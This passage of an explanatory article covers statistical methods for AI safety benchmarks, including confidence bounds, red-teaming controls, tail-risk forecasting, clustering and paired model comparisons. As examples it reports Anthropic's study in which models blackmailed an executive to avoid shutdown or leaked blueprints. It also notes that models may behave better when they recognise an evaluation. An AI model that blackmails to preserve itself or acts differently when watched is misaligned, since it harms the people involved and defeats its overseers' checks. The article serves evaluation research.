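Each of these results depends on the two rates being compared. If 300 items produce no failures, the odds of a 1% failure rate fall by a factor of about 20 relative to a model that never fails, 4.5 relative to a 0.5% rate, and only 1.35 relative to a 0.9% rate. "Strong evidence of safety" therefore has no fixed meaning until the analyst names both rates, preferably before the test.

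The scoring rule must also stay the same, because it determines what counts as a failure. A stricter rule that flags borderline responses raises the measured failure rate, and could make a harm that was too rare for the benchmark common enough for a few hundred items to detect. A laxer rule has the opposite effect, and a judge that overlooks unsafe responses can be the only reason a test shows no failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report none.

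Finally, the formula multiplies probabilities as if the items were independent. If the 300 items were 30 groups of ten near-copies, and the model always passed or failed each group as a whole, the test would amount to 30 trials and the upper bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

### Why a sharper test needs fewer trials

Kaur extends the formula from fixed prompts to red-teaming, in which skilled testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Kaur replaces *p*₁ with *q*₁, the chance that one complete attempt succeeds against an unsafe model, and *p*₀ with *q*₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

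If *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, a single unsuccessful attempt has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so it divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark on which an unsafe model fails 0.1% of items and a safe model fails 0.05% would need about 4,400 items without a failure to reduce the odds as much.

A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough, because the procedure may succeed about as often against safe ones. If *q*₀ is 85%, five unsuccessful attempts together divide the odds by 7.6, less than one attempt did before. If *q*₀ is 90%, the same as the rate against unsafe models, they don't change the odds at all. So we can't tell from an attack success rate on a single model how well the procedure separates safe models from unsafe ones.

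The only direct way to learn *q*₁ is to try the procedure on a *positive control*, a model known to be unsafe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes such models, which researchers build with a hidden fault to find out whether safety methods detect it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely make these models but almost never publish how often their tests detect them.

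The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies when every attempt succeeds. If testers expose the control in all ten of ten independent attempts, the 95% lower bound on *q*₁ is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. If *q*₁ is that low and *q*₀ is 10%, one unsuccessful attempt against a new model would divide the odds by only about 3.5.

An attempt here means a whole testing campaign. A tester who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last response, has made one attempt, though Kaur expects evaluators to be tempted to count a hundred. The control may also be easier to expose than the model under test, particularly if the model under test recognises evaluations and behaves better during them. Finding no failures would then be weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

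### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Another way to get more from a small test is to measure how close each item came to failing. Two items can both produce a safe response even though the chance of an unsafe one was one in fifty for the first and one in a million for the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict the worst case in a much larger set of queries:

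1. For each test query, estimate its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it. The score that one query in 100,000 should exceed is the forecast for the worst query among 100,000.

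The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The upper end of many distributions approaches this shape.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried for misuse, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful response requires many samples. They also assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries, which would not be true of adversaries who adapt to the model.

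Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured whole responses instead. They gave the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the prompts when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

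Few people ask the same question 10,000 times, though millions of users may do so between them. Some of the increase may also come from judge errors, which accumulate over repeated samples. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one of the 10,000 responses for 63% of prompts, even if the model never failed.

Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, and Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then correct for the alteration:

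estimate = average of *h* × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model).

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. A harmful response that is a thousand times more likely under the altered model than under the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response about 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. A newer method, described by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in the rare event.

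Even precise estimates for a list of prompts apply only to those prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. They could use a random 30% of the collection to predict the worst case among unseen rewordings, but a random split puts versions of the same request in both groups, so predicting behaviour on a new subject would be harder.

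In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the straight-line forecast on toxic prompts from real users, measuring the chance that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One possible reason is that the scores curve upwards instead of following the line. Another is that a small test may contain no example of a rare, dangerous kind of request. If one prompt in 100 million is like this, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred. When a model's responses to common requests carry little information about its responses to rare ones, no method of extrapolation can make up for the missing examples. A low forecast therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, although a high one is a good reason to investigate.

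Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. But they warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

OpenAI uses a more direct method called deployment simulation. It removes the old model's responses from recent real conversations, has the new model respond instead, and counts the failures to forecast how often they will occur. Once the model is released, OpenAI can check the forecast against real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that when the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment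 Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages, so it cannot measure rarer ones. By the rule of three, showing that a failure is rarer than that would take about 600,000 messages without one.

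## Items and responses that are not independent

Suppose a researcher writes one scenario, runs a model on it 10,000 times and counts 4,000 unsafe responses. The standard error is half a percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on that scenario is narrow, from 39% to 41%. But the 10,000 responses give almost no indication of whether the model would fail 2% or 90% of the time on another scenario, because they all come from one scenario.

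In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025), a model manages email at a fictional company and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Each rate comes from 100 responses to one prompt. The Wilson interval for Claude Opus 4 is 90% to 98%, but it covers only the randomness in the model's responses to that prompt.

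Changing the scenario moved some rates far outside such intervals. When Anthropic kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero and Claude Sonnet 4's from 79% to 25%. Claude Opus 4's fell only to 86%. A small addition to the original prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from zero to 12%.

In another scenario, Claude Opus 4 could leak military blueprints to a competitor. Anthropic gave it eight goals, with 100 runs for each, and the leak rate ranged from 2% to 84%. The standard error of the average rate, 34.5%, would be 1.7 percentage points if all 800 responses were independent, but it is 10.2 points if we treat the eight rates as the sample. Even the larger figure is rough, because Anthropic chose the goals as four pairs of opposites and did not draw them at random.

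The design suited Anthropic's purpose of finding out whether models would do such things at all. But one scenario is not enough to support the general claim that "Claude Opus 4 blackmails people 96% of the time."

### Two sources of variation

Miller's distinction between the choice of items and the randomness in answers shows what repeated runs can achieve. Let *x* be the failure rate on a single item over many runs. If a benchmark has *n* items and the model answers each one *K* times, the variance of the overall failure rate is

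[ Var(*x*) + E(*x*(1 − *x*)) / *K* ] / *n*.

Var(*x*) measures how much the items differ, and E(*x*(1 − *x*)) is the average randomness in a single response. Adding items shrinks both parts, while adding responses per item shrinks only the second.

In an example from Miller, the items' rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance of the rates across items, Var(*x*), is then 1/12, and the average variance of responses to the same item is 1/6. Collecting two responses per item instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Four responses cut it by half, and more responses can never cut it by more than two-thirds. For the same total number of responses, new items are always at least as good as repeats, but writing an item costs much more than running one again.

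Model A failed 12 of 300 items. It might always fail those 12 and never the others, in which case repeating the test would add nothing. Or it might have a 4% chance of failing each item, in which case a second run would be as informative as 300 new items. A single run isn't enough to tell which is true.

Two runs of the same items can be used to estimate the average randomness, which is half the share of items whose label changes between runs. If 6 of A's 300 items changed label, the average randomness would be 0.01, out of a total variance of 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Eliminating this randomness would narrow A's margin of error by only 14%.

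Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both sources of uncertainty for many pairs of models, mostly on tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. When two models answered the same questions, randomness in their answers usually added more uncertainty to the gap between them than the choice of questions did. Repeated runs can therefore be well worth doing in a comparison. But Wang also criticises studies that report only the spread between repeated runs as their margin of error, because that spread leaves out the effect of choosing the questions.

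Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, takes less computation than repeated runs but can backfire. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word. Miller shows the problem using questions with one-word true-or-false answers. If the model gets an item right 70% of the time at normal temperature, it always gets that item right at temperature 0, and it always gets a 30% item wrong. In the example with evenly spread rates, this removes the randomness but triples Var(*x*), from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer help. The average can also shift. By the same logic, a model with a 4% chance of failing each such item would have a measured failure rate of 0% at temperature 0.

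### How often labels change between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four small open models. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each response a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. Across the five runs at a single temperature, on average 7.8% of prompts received more than one label at temperature 0 and 19.4% did at temperature 1.

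These figures overstate the instability of an ordinary failure rate because some changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. With just two labels, the average share of prompts whose label changed over the 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counted as safe. Part of the remaining variation came from the judge. For one model, 154 prompts each produced five identical responses at temperature 0, but the judge gave mixed labels to the responses for nine of those prompts.

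The instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

A model's responses can vary between runs even at temperature 0, usually because of rounding. Servers process many requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting tiny difference can change one word, after which the rest of the response diverges. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly at temperature 0, but the safety verdict changed in just 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out.

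Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 matched the majority label of five responses only 90.3% of the time. This is good advice when each prompt needs the right label, but it matters less for estimating an overall failure rate, because errors on individual prompts partly offset one another.

Repeating a prompt also leaves its wording unchanged. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran 370 harmful requests five times each on two models at temperature 0. No safety label changed, although the text of one model's responses differed in 98% of repeats. The difference from Larsen's 7.8% may be due to the different models, the use of two labels or a judge that also ran at temperature 0.

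Five models then received each request in four other forms, including a Chinese translation and an indirect question. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests drew a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. A test that repeated only the original wording would have missed this variation.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats wording as a third source of variation, alongside items and repeated runs. Averaging over several wordings reduces this variation. It does not address choices that stay fixed throughout a study, such as the temperature or the scoring method, so the paper recommends reporting how the result changes under other choices.

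### Effective sample size

Items written from the same template, or on the same narrow subject, form a *cluster*, a group that tends to succeed or fail together. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within them).

It is 0 if items in a cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if each cluster passes or fails as a whole.

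Each label has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of labels in the same cluster has covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*), which measures how far they vary together. In clusters of *m* items, every item has *m* − 1 partners, so the variance of the failure rate becomes

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the *design effect*. The number of items divided by the design effect is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would provide the same information.

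Suppose the 300 items in the running example come from 30 templates, ten items each, and ρ is 0.2. If model A fails on one item, its chance of failing on another from the same template is then about 23% instead of 4%. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the effective sample size is about 107. A's standard error rises from 1.1 points to 1.9, so its textbook interval widens from 1.8%–6.2% to 0.3%–7.7%.

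| ρ | Design effect | Effective items out of 300 | Standard error for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.1 points |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 207 | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.6 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 107 | 1.9 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 2.7 points |
| 1 | 10.0 | 30 | 3.6 points |

Repeated responses to one item also form a cluster, so the same formula applies with *K* in place of *m*. As *K* grows, the effective sample size from a single item approaches 1/ρ. In Miller's example with evenly spread rates, ρ is 1/3, so 10,000 responses to one scenario would give no more information about scenarios in general than one response to each of three scenarios. Anthropic's 800 responses in the blueprint scenario had an effective sample size of about 22.

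Measured correlations can be very high. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, collected 6,750 responses to 225 short stories. Repeated responses at temperature 0 were so alike that treating them as independent would have made standard errors about 5.5 times too small. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, each rule generated about 45 questions and ρ was around 0.9. The design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Repeated labels from a judge are also correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

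Neither *GYROval* nor *DiagnosticIQ* is a safety benchmark, but Zhou and colleagues provide evidence of clustering in safety tests. If failures had been independent across the five forms of each request, 26% to 58% of requests, depending on the model, would have drawn at least one unsafe response. The actual range was 12% to 28%, because the same requests tended to fail in several forms.

Unequal clusters reduce the effective sample size more than their average size suggests. Suppose a model treats AdvBench's 24 bomb-making prompts identically and the other 496 prompts are independent. The average cluster has barely more than one item, yet the effective sample size is only 252, because one decision about bombs counts 24 times. When clusters are unequal, *m* in the design effect should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of items.

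Not every group of similar items is a cluster in this sense. A new version of SimpleSafetyTests written to the same brief would cover the same five areas of harm, so differences between the areas add no uncertainty. Differences between templates do add uncertainty, because another team of writers would probably have come up with other templates.

### Prompts or responses?

When a model answers each prompt several times, a report has to make clear whether it is counting prompts or responses. Kaur found an example in the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and found a response more harmful than a fixed reference refusal in four cases. Counted by prompt, the rate is 1.2%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

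But the model had answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is more relevant to a claim about deployment, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it. If "flagged" means that at least one of the five responses was harmful, the total number of harmful responses could be anything from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Dividing the four flagged prompts by 1,640 responses would give an interval of about 0.07% to 0.6%, which looks precise but mixes two units and ignores the correlation between responses to the same prompt. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt were affected.

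### Intervals for clustered data

*Clustered standard errors* estimate the effect of clustering directly from the results, so the analyst doesn't need to know ρ. Miller gives the formula as the ordinary squared standard error plus a term for every pair of items in the same cluster. Except for a negligible correction, it is equivalent to these steps:

1. For each template, subtract the expected number of failures from the actual number. For A the expected number is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4.
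2. Square the differences and add them up.
3. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

If A's 12 failures came from four templates, three from each, the sum would be 4 × 2.6² + 26 × 0.4² = 31.2 and the standard error would be 1.9 points, about the same as for ρ = 0.2. If they came from two templates, six from each, the standard error would be 2.7 points. The published score would be 4% in both cases, so readers can't make this correction unless the developer releases results for each item or template.

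Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests of ability. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were 1.10 times as large. Researchers can use a benchmark's structure to identify likely clusters, but they need the data to estimate how much clustering increases the standard error.

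Another method is to bootstrap whole clusters, resampling templates with all ten of their items instead of single items. With A's failures in four templates, this gives a 95% interval of 1.0% to 8.0%, compared with the clustered textbook interval of 0.4% to 7.6%.

Both methods need many clusters, and here only four templates contain any failures. In simulations with up to 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that textbook intervals contained the true rate too rarely on small samples, even with clustered standard errors. Only a hierarchical Bayesian model had the right coverage at every sample size. In this model, the benchmark has an overall failure rate θ, each template has its own rate drawn from a Beta(*d*θ, *d*(1 − θ)) distribution, and each item fails at its template's rate. A large *d* means the templates have similar failure rates, and ρ equals 1/(*d* + 1). The computer draws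 many pairs of θ and *d* from the prior, weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of failures in each template, and computes the interval from the weighted values of θ.

The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because they generated the data from the same model and priors it assumes. In further checks with other assumptions about performance, its coverage was generally no worse than the textbook method's. However, its prior for *d* gives only a 2% probability to ρ being below 0.2, so it favours strong clustering, and a benchmark with few failures provides little data to outweigh it.

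When a model has no failures, clustered standard errors are zero, just like ordinary ones. The analyst can instead get an upper bound by putting the effective sample size into the rule of three, though Kaur warns that this is only a rough approximation. For 30 templates of ten items with ρ = 0.2, it gives an upper bound of 2.8%. The exact calculation, using the same Beta distributions with *d* fixed at 4, gives 1.8%, compared with 1.0% for independent items. A result with no failures also contains no information about ρ, so the analyst has to estimate it from another model that failed on some of the same items.

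## Comparing two models' failure rates

The claim that model A is safer than model B depends on the difference between their failure rates, which has its own sampling error. We again treat the 300 items as independent draws for now, although clustering would weaken every comparison. We also assume that labelling errors affect both models equally.

### Testing the totals

Many developers publish only totals, such as 12 failures for A and 21 for B. The simplest test treats them as results from two separate sets of 300 items. The two sampling errors are then independent, so their variances add up:

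standard error of the gap = √(1.13² + 1.47²) = 1.86 percentage points.

The observed gap of 3 points is about 1.6 standard errors. If the models had the same true failure rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 11% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*. Researchers conventionally call a gap *statistically significant* if its p-value is below 5%, so A's lead is not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points.

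Bowyer and colleagues discuss two alternatives for small samples. Fisher's exact test uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve and gives a p-value of about 0.15, though its p-values tend to be too high. The Bayesian method draws a failure rate for each model from its Beta distribution and repeats this thousands of times. With flat priors, B's rate is higher than A's in about 94% of the draws.

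Someone who has to choose between the two models today and sees no other difference should pick A. A public claim that A is safer needs stronger evidence, particularly because flat priors treat large differences between models as plausible.

A p-value above 5% doesn't show that the models are equally safe. The interval for the difference in failure rates includes zero, but it also includes the possibility that B fails 6 percentage points more often than A. To show that two models are about equally safe, an analyst has to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then test enough items for the whole interval to fit within that limit.

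Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when the gap between their failure rates is significant, so checking for overlap, as people often do, is a poor way to compare them. With standard errors of 1.13 and 1.47 points, the textbook intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (1.13 + 1.47) = 5.1 points. But the standard error of the gap is 1.86 points, so the gap is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × 1.86 = 3.6 points. Adding the two standard errors assumes that both estimates are far off in opposite directions at once, which is rarer than either being far off alone. If B had failed on 24 items instead of 21, its Wilson interval would run from 5.4% to 11.6% and still overlap A's, which runs from 2.3% to 6.9%, even though the p-value would be about 0.04.

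### Power and sample size

A *false positive* is a significant result when the two models are equally safe. The 5% threshold limits false positives to about one in 20 tests of such models. A test can also miss a real difference. Its *power* is the probability of a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference for which the power reaches a chosen target, usually 80%.

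Suppose model A's true failure rate is 4% and model B's is 7%. The observed gap will vary from one set of 300 items to the next, and it will exceed the 3.6 points needed for significance only about 37% of the time, which is the test's power. If A's rate stayed at 4%, B's would have to be nearly 10% for the power to reach 80%, so the minimum detectable difference is almost 6 points.

The number of items that each model must answer for 80% power is

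*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true failure rates, 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True failure rates | Items per model for 80% power | Power with 300 items per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 | 93% |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 | 65% |
| 7% and 4% | about 900 | 37% |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,320 | 17% |
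| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,670 | 11% |

The figures assume a bell curve, so the power in the last two rows is only approximate. Every row except the one for 7% and 4% describes a halving of the failure rate, and in each of those rows the two models together would be expected to produce between 59 and 70 failures at the required sample size. A developer who wants to show that a new model fails half as often therefore needs enough items to produce roughly that many failures. As models become safer, a benchmark of fixed size becomes less able to show further improvement.

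Kaur calculated the power of eight existing test sets to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power was 18.7% for HarmBench's 400 text items and 22.6% for AdvBench's 520. Even the largest set, with 2,100 multiple-choice questions, reached only 59.3%.

These figures come from 8,000 simulated comparisons for each set. In each one, Kaur drew the two models' failure counts separately, treated the prompts as independent and applied a one-sided 5% test. A one-sided test checks only for an improvement, so it needs fewer prompts per model for 80% power (3,679) than a two-sided test does (4,670). Kaur also assumed the 1% starting rate, since published failure rates for leading models are sparse. At a starting rate of 8%, four of the eight sets had enough power.

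A benchmark large enough to put an upper bound on one model's failure rate can still be too small to compare two models. If a model passes all 520 AdvBench items, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.6%, but 520 items are usually too few to distinguish a true failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

Low power also tends to exaggerate the differences that reach significance. If the true gap is 3 points and only gaps above 3.6 points count as significant, every significant result in A's favour overstates A's advantage. The average significant gap would be about 4.9 points, more than one and a half times the true one. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. In Kaur's HarmBench comparison, the smallest significant result is three failures against none, a gap of 0.75 points when the true gap is 0.5. A company that announces only its significant improvements will therefore tend to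 overstate them, even if its calculations are correct.

### Comparing the models item by item

A and B answered the same 300 items, which the unpaired test does not take into account. Some items are harder than others for nearly every model, so an unlucky selection of items tends to raise both failure rates. A *paired comparison*, which compares the models' labels item by item, removes much of this shared variation.

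The standard paired test for yes-or-no labels is McNemar's test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a version of Llama, describes the exact form:

1. Discard the items on which both models succeed or both fail, because they don't favour either model.
2. Count the remaining items on which only A fails, and those on which only B fails.
3. If the models were equally safe, each of these items would be equally likely to go against either model, like the toss of a fair coin. Calculate how often fair coins would give a split at least this uneven.

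Totals of 12 and 21 failures are compatible with very different results at the item level:

| | Nine shared failures | Four shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 9 | 4 |
| Only A fails | 3 | 8 |
| Only B fails | 12 | 17 |
| Neither fails | 276 | 271 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.035 | 0.11 |

Model A fails 4% of the items and model B fails 7% in both columns, but the difference is significant only in the column where they share nine failures. The test counts only the items that exactly one model failed. With nine shared failures, A alone failed 3 items and B alone failed 12, and 15 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 3.5% of the time. With four shared failures, the counts are 8 and 17, and 25 tosses would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. The p-value would be 0.004 if B also failed all 12 items that A failed, and 0.16 if the models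 shared no failures. The difference is significant if they share at least eight.

A reader who has only the totals therefore can't tell whether A's lead is significant. Releasing the label for each item would settle the matter. If a developer can't release them, Miller suggests reporting the gap, its paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. The correlation is enough to work out the paired standard error from the separate ones:

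paired standard error = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation).

With nine shared failures, the correlation is 0.54, which reduces the standard error of the gap from 1.86 points to 1.28. With four, the correlation is 0.21 and the standard error is 1.66 points. Miller illustrates the value of paired analysis with two fictional models. One leads on two of three benchmarks, but only its deficit on the third is significant in a paired analysis.

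The bell curve is no more reliable here than it was for a single failure rate. With nine shared failures, dividing the gap by its paired standard error gives a p-value of about 0.02, while the exact McNemar test gives 0.035. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons on small samples and found that all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried contained the true gap less often than they should have. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation. For a simple significance test on a few hundred items, the exact McNemar test is easier and doesn't rely on the bell curve.

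An exact two-sided McNemar test can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements between the models. If A failed on no items and B failed on five, all five disagreements would go against B, but five fair coin flips all land the same way 6.25% of the time. Knowing more about those five items would not make the gap significant.

*SudoBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle authorization, has only 45 paired scenarios, so six disagreements in the same direction amount to a gap of 13 points, and no smaller gap can be significant. The paper includes a table of the gap needed for each possible number of disagreements. It also marks results that are significant but smaller than the minimum detectable difference. Other benchmark papers could usefully mark such results too, because they deserve particular caution.

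### How many items a paired comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of items in a paired comparison:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [ω² + σ²(A)/*K*(A) + σ²(B)/*K*(B)] / δ².

- δ is the true difference that the test should be able to detect.
- *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the same 1.96 and 0.84 as in the unpaired formula, for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power.
- ω² measures how much the difference between the models varies from item to item. To calculate it, take each model's failure rate on each item over many runs, subtract one from the other, and find the variance of the results. It is small when both models find the same items hard.
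- σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the average randomness in a single response from each model.
- *K*(A) and *K*(B) are the numbers of responses that each model gives per item.

In Miller's main example, ω² is 1/9 and the responses have no randomness. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power then takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

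The figure of 969 questions comes from a small error. Miller derives ω² = 1/9 from two models whose item scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's scores then have a variance of 1/12, and the covariance between the two models' scores is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12 and the formula gives 727 questions. The 969 would be correct if the correlation were one third. Either way, detecting a 3-point difference between two models of moderate ability takes more items than most small safety benchmarks have.

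Collecting more responses per item can make considerably smaller differences detectable when a model's responses to the same item vary a lot. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

When each model gives one response per item, labeled safe or unsafe, the expression in square brackets equals *d* − δ², where *d* is the share of items on which the labels differ. If the true disagreement rate is 5%, as in the example with nine shared failures, detecting the 3-point difference with 80% power would take about 430 items. At the disagreement rate in the example with four shared failures, it would take about 720. The unpaired test needs about 900 items for each model. Analysts can estimate *d* from a pilot run or from earlier models before deciding how many items to write.

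Pairing helps about as much on real data. For 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard of general abilities, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the number of items needed for McNemar's test with the number needed under an unpaired formula. The unpaired number was larger for every pair, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39 (median 2.15). These results matched the theoretical factor of about 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. Scores may be less correlated on a safety benchmark that models rarely fail than on a knowledge test, so the factor could be smaller there.

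Pairing doesn't make a small benchmark large enough to compare two models when failures are very rare. At Kaur's rates of 1% and 0.5%, the most favourable case is that the safer model fails only on items that the other model also fails on. Every disagreement then counts against the less safe model, but the models disagree on only about one item in 200. An exact two-sided test needs six disagreements to show a significant difference, and it takes about 1,600 items to have an 80% chance of finding that many.

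### Ranking many models

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally safe and an analyst tested every pair at the 5% level, we would expect two or three false positives. The chance of at least one would be about 60%. It would be 90% if the tests were independent, but each model appears in nine of them, so one model's unlucky result can affect all nine.

The same problem arises when someone picks out the most striking gap after seeing the results. The best and worst of ten equally safe models will usually look quite different, and a test designed for two models chosen in advance will give too small a p-value for that difference.

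The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 45 pairs a p-value must be below 0.0011. The Holm procedure is slightly less strict and gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first one that is above its threshold. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot responses, uses the Holm procedure with McNemar's test.

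The p-value of 0.035 for the difference between A and B would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction in a ranking of ten models. Neither would the p-value of 0.004 that they would get if B failed every item that A failed. With the correction, an unpaired comparison of 4% with 7% would need about 1,900 items per model for 80% power, instead of 900.

Testing each pair separately also becomes unwieldy. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) instead uses a single statistical model that estimates each AI model's average score and allows for differences between questions. With only two AI models, this approach gives the same results as Miller's paired method. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six open models that had answered 1,497 multiple-choice questions and found that claims about which model ranked higher held up only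 when the analysis accounted for both pairing and multiple comparisons.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published a ranking based on far fewer questions. Its *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) was the first to give ten chatbots' scores by name. NewsGuard's reason was that a year of audits had made the data for each company "robust enough to draw conclusions". According to Euronews (2025), researchers tested each chatbot with 30 prompts, three for each of ten false claims. One prompt was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one was meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

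According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its responses (3 of 30), Gemini in 16.67% (5 of 30), Perplexity in 46.67% (14 of 30) and Inflection's Pi in 56.67% (17 of 30). ChatGPT and Meta AI each repeated false claims in 12 of 30 responses, and Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat each did so in 11.

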